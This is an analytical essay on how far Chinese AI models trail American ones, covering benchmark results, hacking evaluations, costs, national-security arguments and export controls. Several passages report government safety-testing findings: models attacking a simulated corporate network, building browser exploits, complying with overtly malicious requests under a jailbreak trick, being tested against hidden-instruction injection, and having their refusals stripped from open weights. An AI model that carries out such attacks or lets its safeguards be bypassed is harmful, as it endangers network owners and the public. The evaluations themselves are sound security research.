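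The institutes also ran K3 on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it access and directs it to attack. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3's one success is weaker evidence of what it could do against a well-run network. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

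These results are preliminary. The institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, as CAISI had done before.

The institutes didn't convert this difference into months, but CAISI's GLM-5.2 report allows a rough guess. In that report GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 40.7% on ExploitBench. K3 scored lower in July, so it was probably at least three months behind on this benchmark. It also did better than GLM-5.2, whose hacking skills CAISI had matched to an American model from February, five months before K3. (The two sets of scores aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 got 21.4% in one and 24.4% in the other.) A lag of three to five months would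 be no longer than the one AISI had just measured. But American models had improved so quickly since the spring that a few months now made the difference between occasional success and near mastery.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's uneven results. US officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few good examples of hacking. This is plausible for K3, but GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier in hacking than it was overall, so not all Chinese models are especially weak at hacking.

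### The autumn of 2026

By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and claimed that it beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Z.ai produced this result itself, and CAISI had not confirmed the company's previous claim to be level with recent Claude models.

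According to *GLM-5.3*, an article in the open-model newsletter Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, the gaps between release dates understate the American lead.

Bloomberg Intelligence tracks the gap between US and Chinese models using scores on the LiveBench puzzles. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) says that Bloomberg's figure averaged 10% to 15% over the year to mid-2026 and fell to 6% in June, a record low. On 5 October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, Bloomberg announced that the gap was 3%, though The Business Times of Singapore added that only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. A report in November pointed in the opposite direction from Bloomberg's.

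On 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected a possible lag of "up to nine months" for Chinese models. The article starts from a September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and supposes that the lag would grow to nine if obstacles to distillation slow Chinese developers further. It also mentions tighter rules on renting chips abroad and a reported delay to Z.ai's next release. Its closest thing to a measurement is a comparison, attributed to Epoch AI, that found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

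Tom's Hardware reports that the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. Some of the widening of the gap since July comes from these changes.

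| Date | Evaluator | Models compared | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5 | Hacking (Cybench) | 40% against 74% |
| Nov 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 | Hacking (Cybench) | 40% against 74% |
| 2023 to Dec 2025 | Epoch AI | Best of each country | ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US frontier | Overall | 8 months |
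| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | Hacking | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US trend | ECI (own estimate) | 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 and leading US models | Exploit development | 0 of 41 against 20 of 41 |
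| Sept 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and frontier | General | 3 to 6 months |
| Oct 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best | LiveBench | 81.1 against 83.4 |
| By Nov 2026 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5 | General | 6 to 7 months |
| Nov 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese models and frontier | Projection | Up to 9 months |

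### Is the gap narrowing?

The gap narrowed after 2024. On the ECI, it fell from 14 months to an average of seven. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used outside data, also found that open models had moved closer over two years, to four to eight months behind. The evidence for any trend since 2025 is thinner.

CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months in May 2026 to six in July, but CAISI changed its tests in between, and GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench, which was in both sets. AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 in 2026. This is better evidence that the gap is narrowing, because AISI kept a fixed set of 70 tasks to compare models over time. But the two ranges overlap, and the later one is based on two models and covers only hacking.

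The error bars are wide enough to hide a change of several months in the US lead. Epoch AI's interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2 points, or nearly eleven months of progress if the frontier rises by 15 points a year. The intervals for Z.ai's GLM-5 (143.9 to 153.0) and Claude Opus 4.6 (152.4 to 163.1) overlap by only about half a point, so the American model is almost certainly better, but the length of its lead is much less certain. Epoch AI later changed how it calculates the ECI, which complicates comparisons over time. *Our latest work* lists the new statistical model, which Epoch AI began using on 4 November 2026 to improve these intervals.

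Chinese models have most likely been about half a year behind US models since 2025, with the gap in hacking narrowing modestly up to the summer of 2026. The gap may have widened since then, but none of the autumn's figures comes from a test that stayed the same throughout. Bloomberg Intelligence reported the steepest change, a fall from 15% to 3%, but it relies on a single leaderboard.

People describe the same numbers very differently. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at Johns Hopkins University, told The Korea Times that the gap was "narrow and fragile". In December, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the ECI showed China was "nowhere close to catching up". Qian is right that the index has never shown China level with the US, but "nowhere close" is a strong way to describe a gap of half a year.

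### Differences by field

The lag varies widely between skills, which an overall figure doesn't show. The table compares each of GLM-5.2's scores with the highest score among the three American models in CAISI's July results (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5).

| Benchmark | Skill | GLM-5.2 (%) | Best US model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |
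| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser engine | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public code | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 95.5 | 97.7 | 2.2 |
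| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97.8 | 98.7 | 0.9 |

Chinese and US models are practically level in competition mathematics. On the SMT test, which has 58 problems, the difference is about half a problem, and GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on two of the three tests. But every model scores 95% or more on these tests, and the gap seems to return on harder mathematics. The website Aigazine reports that Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind around the start of 2026 on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of much more difficult problems, and that the gap was clearer on the harder levels.

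Chinese models trail US models most on long tasks where a model has to plan, use tools and recover from its own mistakes. Like V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 trailed by much more on the private PortBench than on the public SWE-Bench Verified.

Chinese models also trail in safeguards, though less uniformly than before. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 did better in 2026. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and CAISI could not hijack it with the publicly known attacks it tried, which hide instructions in emails or documents. But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can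 also remove its refusals.

### Price

Chinese models are often cheaper to run. A full run on AISI's cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI also compared the cost of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

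These ratios somewhat exaggerate the Chinese cost advantage because AISI compared each Chinese model with an American flagship that had reached the same level months earlier, and American companies also sell smaller, cheaper models. V4 Pro still beat one of those, GPT-5.4 mini, in most of CAISI's cost comparisons. The Chinese discount also shrinks near the frontier. Kimi K3 cost roughly $12 per million tokens at launch, close to Anthropic's mid-priced models and about 40% less than Opus 4.8.

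AISI used advertised prices, which may not reflect what a model costs to run. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the LiveBench figures, describes a brutal price war among Chinese developers and thinks the industry may not make a profit until 2030. Customers still save money, but prices set in those conditions are weak evidence that the Chinese models are more efficient.

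## Why would a lead of some months matter to national security?

American officials and companies give four main reasons why a lead of about half a year could matter to national security. The lead might grow by itself once AI speeds up AI research. It might give defenders time to repair software before a rival learns to attack it. Soldiers and spies might turn it into an advantage over their Chinese counterparts. And it might give the US more say over international rules for AI. (It could also buy time for safety work, which raises questions of its own.)

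All four reasons appear in Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible futures. In the first, Washington tightens export controls, stops Chinese labs from distilling American models and speeds up the adoption of AI. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, so a capability that a US company releases in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington does none of this, and Chinese models trail by only a few months.

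Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first future. It asks the government to make chips scarcer for its Chinese competitors, to clarify that distilling its models without permission is illegal, and to promote American AI abroad. It also doesn't derive the range of 12 to 24 months from any data, and writes only that such a lead "may be possible".

The second future looks a lot like the present. In May, Anthropic put the US lead at several months or more. Yet it writes that democracies would have "no security advantages" over China in AI if Chinese models were a few months behind and China adopted them quickly. If this is right, today's lead is worth little in itself and is valuable mainly as something to build on.

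### Compounding

Companies already use AI systems to help build the next ones. If better systems speed up this work more, the country with the best models will also improve them fastest, and a lead of a few months could become a lasting one. Anthropic adds that compute strengthens the effect, because a company with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and train a better model, which then helps with the next experiments.

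Such a feedback loop doesn't by itself lengthen a lead in months. Suppose the US and China have the same loop and China enters it six months later. China then reaches every level of ability six months after the US, however fast both improve. What the loop changes is how much those six months are worth. If ability means something that can double, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, then:

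US ability ÷ Chinese ability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If AI capability doubles every 12 months, a six-month lead makes American models about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones. If using AI to improve AI cuts the doubling time to three months, the same lead makes them four times as capable. If progress gets harder and doubling takes 24 months, the ratio falls to about 1.2. The lead itself grows only if China improves more slowly than the US did at the same level, for example because it has fewer chips. The case for a lasting lead therefore depends at least as much on compute as on AI that improves AI.

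In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI self-improvement would keep accelerating. They argue that it gives a durable advantage only if growth is exponential, and they expect diminishing returns instead. With current methods, each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. They also expect hardware and electricity to become the bottlenecks, and think competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves.

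China has an advantage in electricity. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, Chan told Congress, and in four years it has added as much as the entire US grid. But China is short of advanced chips, and if chips turn out to be the bottleneck, it will slow down first.

Public measurements from 2026 show AI progress speeding up, but they don't show a growing lead. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would more compute or better training methods, and the institute doesn't know whether the latest jump is the start of a new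 trend. Anthropic writes that frontier models increasingly do AI research, but gives no figure for how much faster this makes the research.

Over the same period, open-weight models went from 6–10 months behind the best closed models in hacking to 4–7 months behind, according to AISI's tests. With a doubling time of eight months, the older lag means the closed models were 1.7 to 2.4 times as able as the open ones, and with a doubling time of 4.7 months, the newer lag means they were 1.8 to 2.8 times as able. By this rough calculation, the gap in ability did not shrink even though the lag did.

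China can also benefit when American AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories use American models in their own AI research, which would give them part of the speed-up. Ideas are even harder to keep from competitors. Arbel and Tokson describe how OpenAI kept the methods behind its reasoning model o1 secret when it released the model in September 2024. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had R1 ready four months later.

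Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. These leads lasted because they required huge investment, factories and practical experience that a rival couldn't download. An AI lead is most likely to last where it depends on such things, so a lead in chips is more likely to last than a lead in models.

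### Time to patch

A lead can also give American defenders early warning of flaws in their software. If they are the first to have a model that finds unknown flaws, they can fix those flaws before a rival gets an equally good model, leaving the rival fewer to exploit. On this argument, each extra month of lead makes American networks somewhat safer.

Claude Mythos Preview is a test case. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to everyone. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain the decision in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. They were most worried that the model could both build the parts of an exploit, which is a working method of attacking through a flaw, and combine them into a complete attack.

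The partners used their head start. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and helped Mozilla find 271 flaws in an early version of Firefox, according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. Anthropic says Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox that April than in all of 2025.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the model. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Chrome's V8 engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on none.

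Anthropic gains if people see a competitor's free model as dangerous, so its test results call for some caution. But Z.ai makes similar claims. Its own unverified results put GLM-5.3 level with even the newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at turning them into attacks (54.4% against 78.0%), according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

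If GLM-5.3 does match Mythos Preview, defenders had a little over four months' warning before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and nearly five before the planned release of its weights, which would let criminals download it. The Chinese government may have had a comparable model sooner. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief, a national security website, that China operates models that are not public.

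A four-month lead is enough time to repair some systems but far too little for others. Mozilla can write a fix and send it to Firefox users within days. An industry specialist in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap, open-weight hacking tools to do the most damage to networked cameras, door controls and heating systems, whose owners often don't know what they have installed and leave it unpatched for years.

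A published fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In another of Anthropic's tests, described by Kumari, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and a second known flaw. It combined the two into a working exploit after eight hours and 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Anyone who hadn't yet installed the fixes would have been exposed.

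Defenders also need access to the leading model. Saxe objects in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the US withheld its most advanced model from defenders just as attackers got GLM-5.2, which was nearly as good. Restricting Mythos Preview to a few partners kept it away from criminals, but it also left most hospitals and small companies with no warning time of their own. They benefited only when a partner fixed software they used.

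Even so, the warning-time argument has the best evidence of the four. Mozilla and others found and fixed hundreds of flaws during a lead of only about four months.

### Military and intelligence advantage

Armed forces with better AI might find targets faster, plan better and control larger swarms of drones. China's military already buys commercial AI, and Anthropic writes that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate uncrewed vehicles. If better models make armed forces stronger, a country with a lead in models should gain a military lead.

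In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), David Feith, a former National Security Council official who favours export controls, gave two examples of what is at stake. On the first night of its 2025 war with Iran, Israel struck dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders individually. Ukraine launched autonomous drones deep inside Russia to attack strategic aircraft. Neither Israel nor Ukraine leads in frontier models, so the examples show how much armed forces can gain from AI they have learned to use, even if it isn't the best model.

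Sources disagree about how quickly armed forces can learn to use new AI. Anthropic claims that a government can field a new capability in "weeks, not years", whether for targeting, finding software flaws or controlling swarms. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to seven months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, arguing that armed forces need years to absorb AI. Neither offers evidence for its timescale.

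Practical obstacles make years more plausible for most weapons. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that most projects get stuck between a prototype and something troops can trust. They need clean data, secure computers, clear rules on who may decide what, and connections to old equipment. The Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or sensors, and in a war the enemy would try to cut the connection. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works without a reliable connection, but the project is at an early stage.

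An American company's lead also doesn't guarantee that the Pentagon can use its models. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified US networks and had a $200 million defence contract. After it refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute had nothing to do with China, but American forces risked losing access to one of the best American models.

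So far there is little sign that AI has changed the military balance. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report for the US bank's clients, finds no decisive shift between the major powers, only gradual gains in intelligence, logistics and decision-making that may add up over time. Even a large lead might not overcome nuclear deterrence. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so hackers would struggle to disable them.

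Anthropic's claim about "weeks" is most believable for hacking and analysing intelligence, because an agency can run a new model on its own computers without waiting for a new aircraft or retraining a whole army. A six-month lead could matter for those uses, but for weapons it could easily be over before the new model reached the troops.

### Standards and negotiations

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US and China planned a protocol to keep the most powerful AI models away from non-state actors. The Cipher Brief reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US could have such discussions with China "because we are in the lead". The argument is that countries want the best AI and will accept American terms because the US can grant or refuse access to it. Anthropic expects a larger lead to attract more allies, give those allies more influence over global rules,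 and make Beijing more willing to cooperate on AI safety and trade.

Bessent's remark is weak evidence for this. A member of the government has an obvious reason to credit American strength, and China may have wanted a protocol simply because it also fears criminals with powerful AI. The talks also took place in the month when CAISI estimated the lead at eight months, so if a lead did persuade China to talk, it didn't need to be 12 to 24 months.

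China has its own sources of leverage. According to JPMorganChase, its control of critical minerals has made Washington reluctant to retaliate in trade disputes. China's open-weight models are also gaining customers abroad and, with them, influence over technical standards. Countries tend to build their rules and systems around the technology they use, even if other technology scores higher on tests. In Anthropic's second future, Beijing wins much of the developing world with slightly weaker but cheaper models.

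Protecting a lead can also reduce American influence. Mint reports that around the time of GLM-5.2's release, the Trump administration asked Anthropic to block people outside the US from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A foreign company that might suddenly lose access to its American model has a good reason to choose a Chinese one that it can download and keep.

### Diffusion and the reply to it

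Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a more general reason to doubt that a short lead matters much. He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which can change most of an economy. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leading countries in past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies across the whole economy, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. His historical cases come from Britain, the US, Germany and Japan, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), and he pays particular attention to education and training.

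Applied to AI, the objection is that the country that adopts AI better could become more powerful even if its models were always half a year behind. On this view, a country's power depends on how productive its economy is, and a new technology greatly raises productivity only after a great many organisations have changed how they work. This takes far longer than the few months by which China trails, and in the meantime China can copy or develop most of what it needs.

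China's policy fits this view. Through a programme called "AI Plus", Chinese policymakers want to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, research, education and government services. They especially emphasise robots and other physical uses, which are a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. Chan told Congress that AGI is not their aim. JPMorganChase describes the US as betting that frontier capability will bring a strategic advantage, and China as betting that widespread use will matter more.

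In December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, Ding said in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) that the idea that China was about to overtake the US in AI was an illusion. The Wire China summarises his view as that the US is better at spreading key technologies. This judgement dates from around the publication of his 2024 book and may not reflect China's latest efforts. But the US doesn't stand out in AI adoption. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford figures that rank it 24th in the world, at 28%, compared with 61% in Singapore.

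Defenders of a lead can accept Ding's history but argue that AI differs from earlier technologies such as the electric motor because an AI model can help develop its successor. If that feedback became strong enough, the leader would have far more powerful AI by the time the follower had spread today's models through its economy. Anthropic also expects AI to speed up research in chips, biotechnology and materials, which would extend a lead in AI to those fields.

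A lead of some months could also matter for hacking, because one agency or criminal group with a good model may be enough to carry out an attack, even if the wider economy hasn't adopted AI. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at Dream found that an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

Hacking is the stronger objection to Ding's argument. Models already find and exploit flaws within hours, so a lead of months clearly matters there. A lead could eventually compound faster than AI spreads, but the gap in months hasn't grown so far, and a stronger model still has to spread before it changes an economy. Anthropic accepts part of Ding's point. It considers model capability the most important part of the competition, but warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. For economic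 strength and most military uses, Ding's argument still looks better supported than the case that a lead of a few months matters.

### Capability without a ranking

Some of these arguments depend more than others on the size of the lead. Warning time depends on it most directly, because each extra month lets defenders repair more, until they have repaired all they can. A lead in military AI helps only if it lasts longer than the armed forces take to put a model into service, so a lead of 12 to 24 months might be useful where one of six months is not. Compounding depends less on the size of the lead today than on which side improves faster in the future. Bargaining power depends only loosely on the size of the lead, because it also depends on trade and on whose models other countries use.

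A lead measures relative capability, or how one country's models compare with another's. Some dangers depend instead on absolute capability, or what a model can do regardless of what other models can do. For instance, Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone gave it access. These companies face the same danger from K3 whether the best American model is four months ahead of it or ten.

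Attackers don't need the best model in the world. Some used to buy malicious AI tools or stolen access to commercial models from other criminals. Now they can download GLM-5.2 and use it to write phishing emails and fraud scripts, an analyst at the security company Halcyon said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, described by Kumari, GLM-5.3 could still perform most of its normal tasks after its refusals were weakened. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in simulated intelligence and weapons work but were often capable enough to cause concern.

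High test scores don't mean skilled attacks are already common. In June 2026, Axios reported that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs researchers had seen in real use weren't very good, because few attackers knew how to get the most out of the models. To judge the danger, an agency needs evidence of actual attacks as well as test results.

For dangers like these, a government can use an absolute threshold, which triggers action based on what a model can do, regardless of who built it or how it ranks. For example, it could require hospitals and power companies to install security fixes faster once any downloadable model can complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attackers Chan warned Congress about might split a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company notices what they are doing. A threshold would suit that danger too, because knowing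 which country is ahead doesn't help to stop them.

The gap is still useful for estimating when a danger will arrive, meaning how soon an open-weight model will cross a threshold that a closed American model has already crossed. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, and adding AISI's lag of four to seven months gives a date between August and November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, within that range. One match is weak evidence, but an official setting a deadline for hospitals could reasonably use the threshold to decide what they must do and the lag to decide how soon.

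## Can the gap show whether export controls work?

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the aim of the chip controls in September 2022, three weeks before the first big rule. He said the US had previously tried to stay a few generations ahead of its rivals, but in advanced chips it now needed "as large of a lead as possible". He gave no number, so no measurement can show that the US has achieved that aim. The capability gap also compares AI models rather than chips.

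Officials cared about chips because of what they expected from AI. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* explains that they had been following scaling laws, the observed pattern that larger training runs produce more capable models. If the pattern held, a country without the best chips would struggle to build the best models. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the controls are therefore mainly about AI and only secondarily about semiconductors. Someone who agrees will judge the controls by the lead in models, and may well reach a different verdict from someone who takes Sullivan at his word and judges them by the lead in chips.

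### Changing rules

| Date | What the US did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had adapted for China |
| December 2024 | Banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need |
| April 2025 | Blocked the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China |
| July 2025 | Allowed the H20 again |
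| December 2025 | Agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip |
| January 2026 | Set licensing terms for the H200; the House passed a bill on renting chips remotely |
| May 2026 | Told companies that they need a licence to sell to Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad |
| Autumn 2026 | Tightened the rules for data centres in Asia that rent chips to Chinese customers |

Several of these decisions closed loopholes in earlier ones. The 2022 rule covered only chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. When the 2023 rule covered those too, Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the new limits. The H20's strong memory makes it good at running trained models. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* criticises US officials for taking months to act on the chip despite warnings.

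Another loophole seems to have been accidental. In January 2025 the Biden administration folded its limits on sales to Chinese firms abroad into a broader rule. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025 without replacing it. As Feith told the Senate, Chinese firms in China still couldn't buy Blackwells, Nvidia's best chips, but their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore apparently could. The Commerce Department's May 2026 statement closed that route.

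Beijing also decides which chips reach China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider H200 sales to China case by case and capped shipments at half of the chip's US sales. By April China had received none. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that warns about risks from AI, the Chinese government had told its AI companies to hold off on buying them to protect its own chip industry.

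For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally rent time on Nvidia chips in other countries, without the chips ever crossing the Chinese border. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model on them and fly home with it. The House's Remote Access Security Act would let the government control such rentals, but in June Feith was still urging the Senate to pass it.

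### The same gap, opposite conclusions

After DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the export controls had failed, though Nvidia would sell more chips without them. Elbaum (2026), who does not share Nvidia's commercial interest, reached a similar but milder conclusion in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*. He took the narrowing gap on Arena as a sign that chip controls are not enough to keep a strategic lead, because distillation lets Chinese companies skip much of the computing.

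Anthropic calls the same controls "incredibly successful". It argues that Chinese models are close to American ones only because of Chinese talent, loopholes in the rules and large-scale distillation, so the US should close the loopholes. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the think tank CFR, argues in its *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that Kimi K3 shows China becoming more reliant on American technology. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on American chips in Thailand and on data it had taken from American laboratories.

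Supporters and critics of export controls could each explain almost any change in the gap. If it grew to 14 months, supporters would credit the controls and critics could credit faster American research. If it shrank to two months, critics would say the controls had failed and supporters would ask for stricter ones. The gap can't settle the argument because both camps are making claims about how far behind China would be without the controls, which nobody has observed. A seven-month gap is a success if it would otherwise have been one month, but the controls achieved nothing if it would have been seven months anyway.

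Gregory Allen, who advises CSIS on AI, judged it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without the controls China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. He made that judgment in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee. But Fortune (2025) reported that he also wrote, after R1's release, that it was unrealistic to expect a US lead of more than a year or two, "even with extremely aggressive export controls".

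A new rule also affects the gap only after a long delay. A Chinese developer keeps the chips it already owns, and its next model may be half trained when the rule takes effect. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1's success in January 2025 was therefore mostly evidence about the loophole in the 2022 rule, although people often used it to judge all the controls. Similarly, a model that a Chinese company released in October 2026 can't show much about rental rules from the same autumn. The delay is even longer for controls on chipmaking tools, because these controls don't reduce the number of chips available for training until a factory has been built or abandoned.

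Export controls may also have effects that model scores don't measure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), an essay by Lennart Heim, argues that controls can affect a whole AI industry more easily than a single training run. Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few machines can still make one excellent product by using all of them on it, but it will have trouble making many products, or enough of that one for all its customers. The capability gap compares only the best models, and a country short of chips can protect those from the shortage the longest.

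### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that supports tighter controls, has estimated the gap that chips alone should produce. As ChinaTalk describes the calculation, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. IFP infers a lead of about 13 months from how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. It then estimates that distillation lets China make up about 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured.

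Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute ratio adds 13/4, or 3.25, months to the lead. If that rate holds for other ratios:

lead without distillation = 3.25 months × log₂(compute ratio)

The table applies this to several published figures for the US advantage.

| US compute advantage | Where the figure comes from | Implied lead without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | IFP, August 2026, compute that each country can use | 11 months |
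| 16 times | IFP, in ChinaTalk | 13 months |
| 50 times | IFP, lower figure for production of computing power | 18 months |
| 100 times | IFP, upper figure for production of computing power | 22 months |

The formula also explains why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The 6.5 months that distillation recovers are equivalent to two doublings, or a fourfold increase. On this account, distillation reduces a 16-fold disadvantage to a fourfold one.

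At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, even large changes in China's chip supply move the gap by only a few months. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, a third of China's total compute. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of compute.) Without those chips, China would have had two-thirds as much compute, and the American lead would have been about two months longer. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million chips, so the effect could be anywhere from one to four months. Epoch's uncertainty about a single Chinese model's score can be larger than that, so the US could stop all smuggling and see no clear change in the gap.

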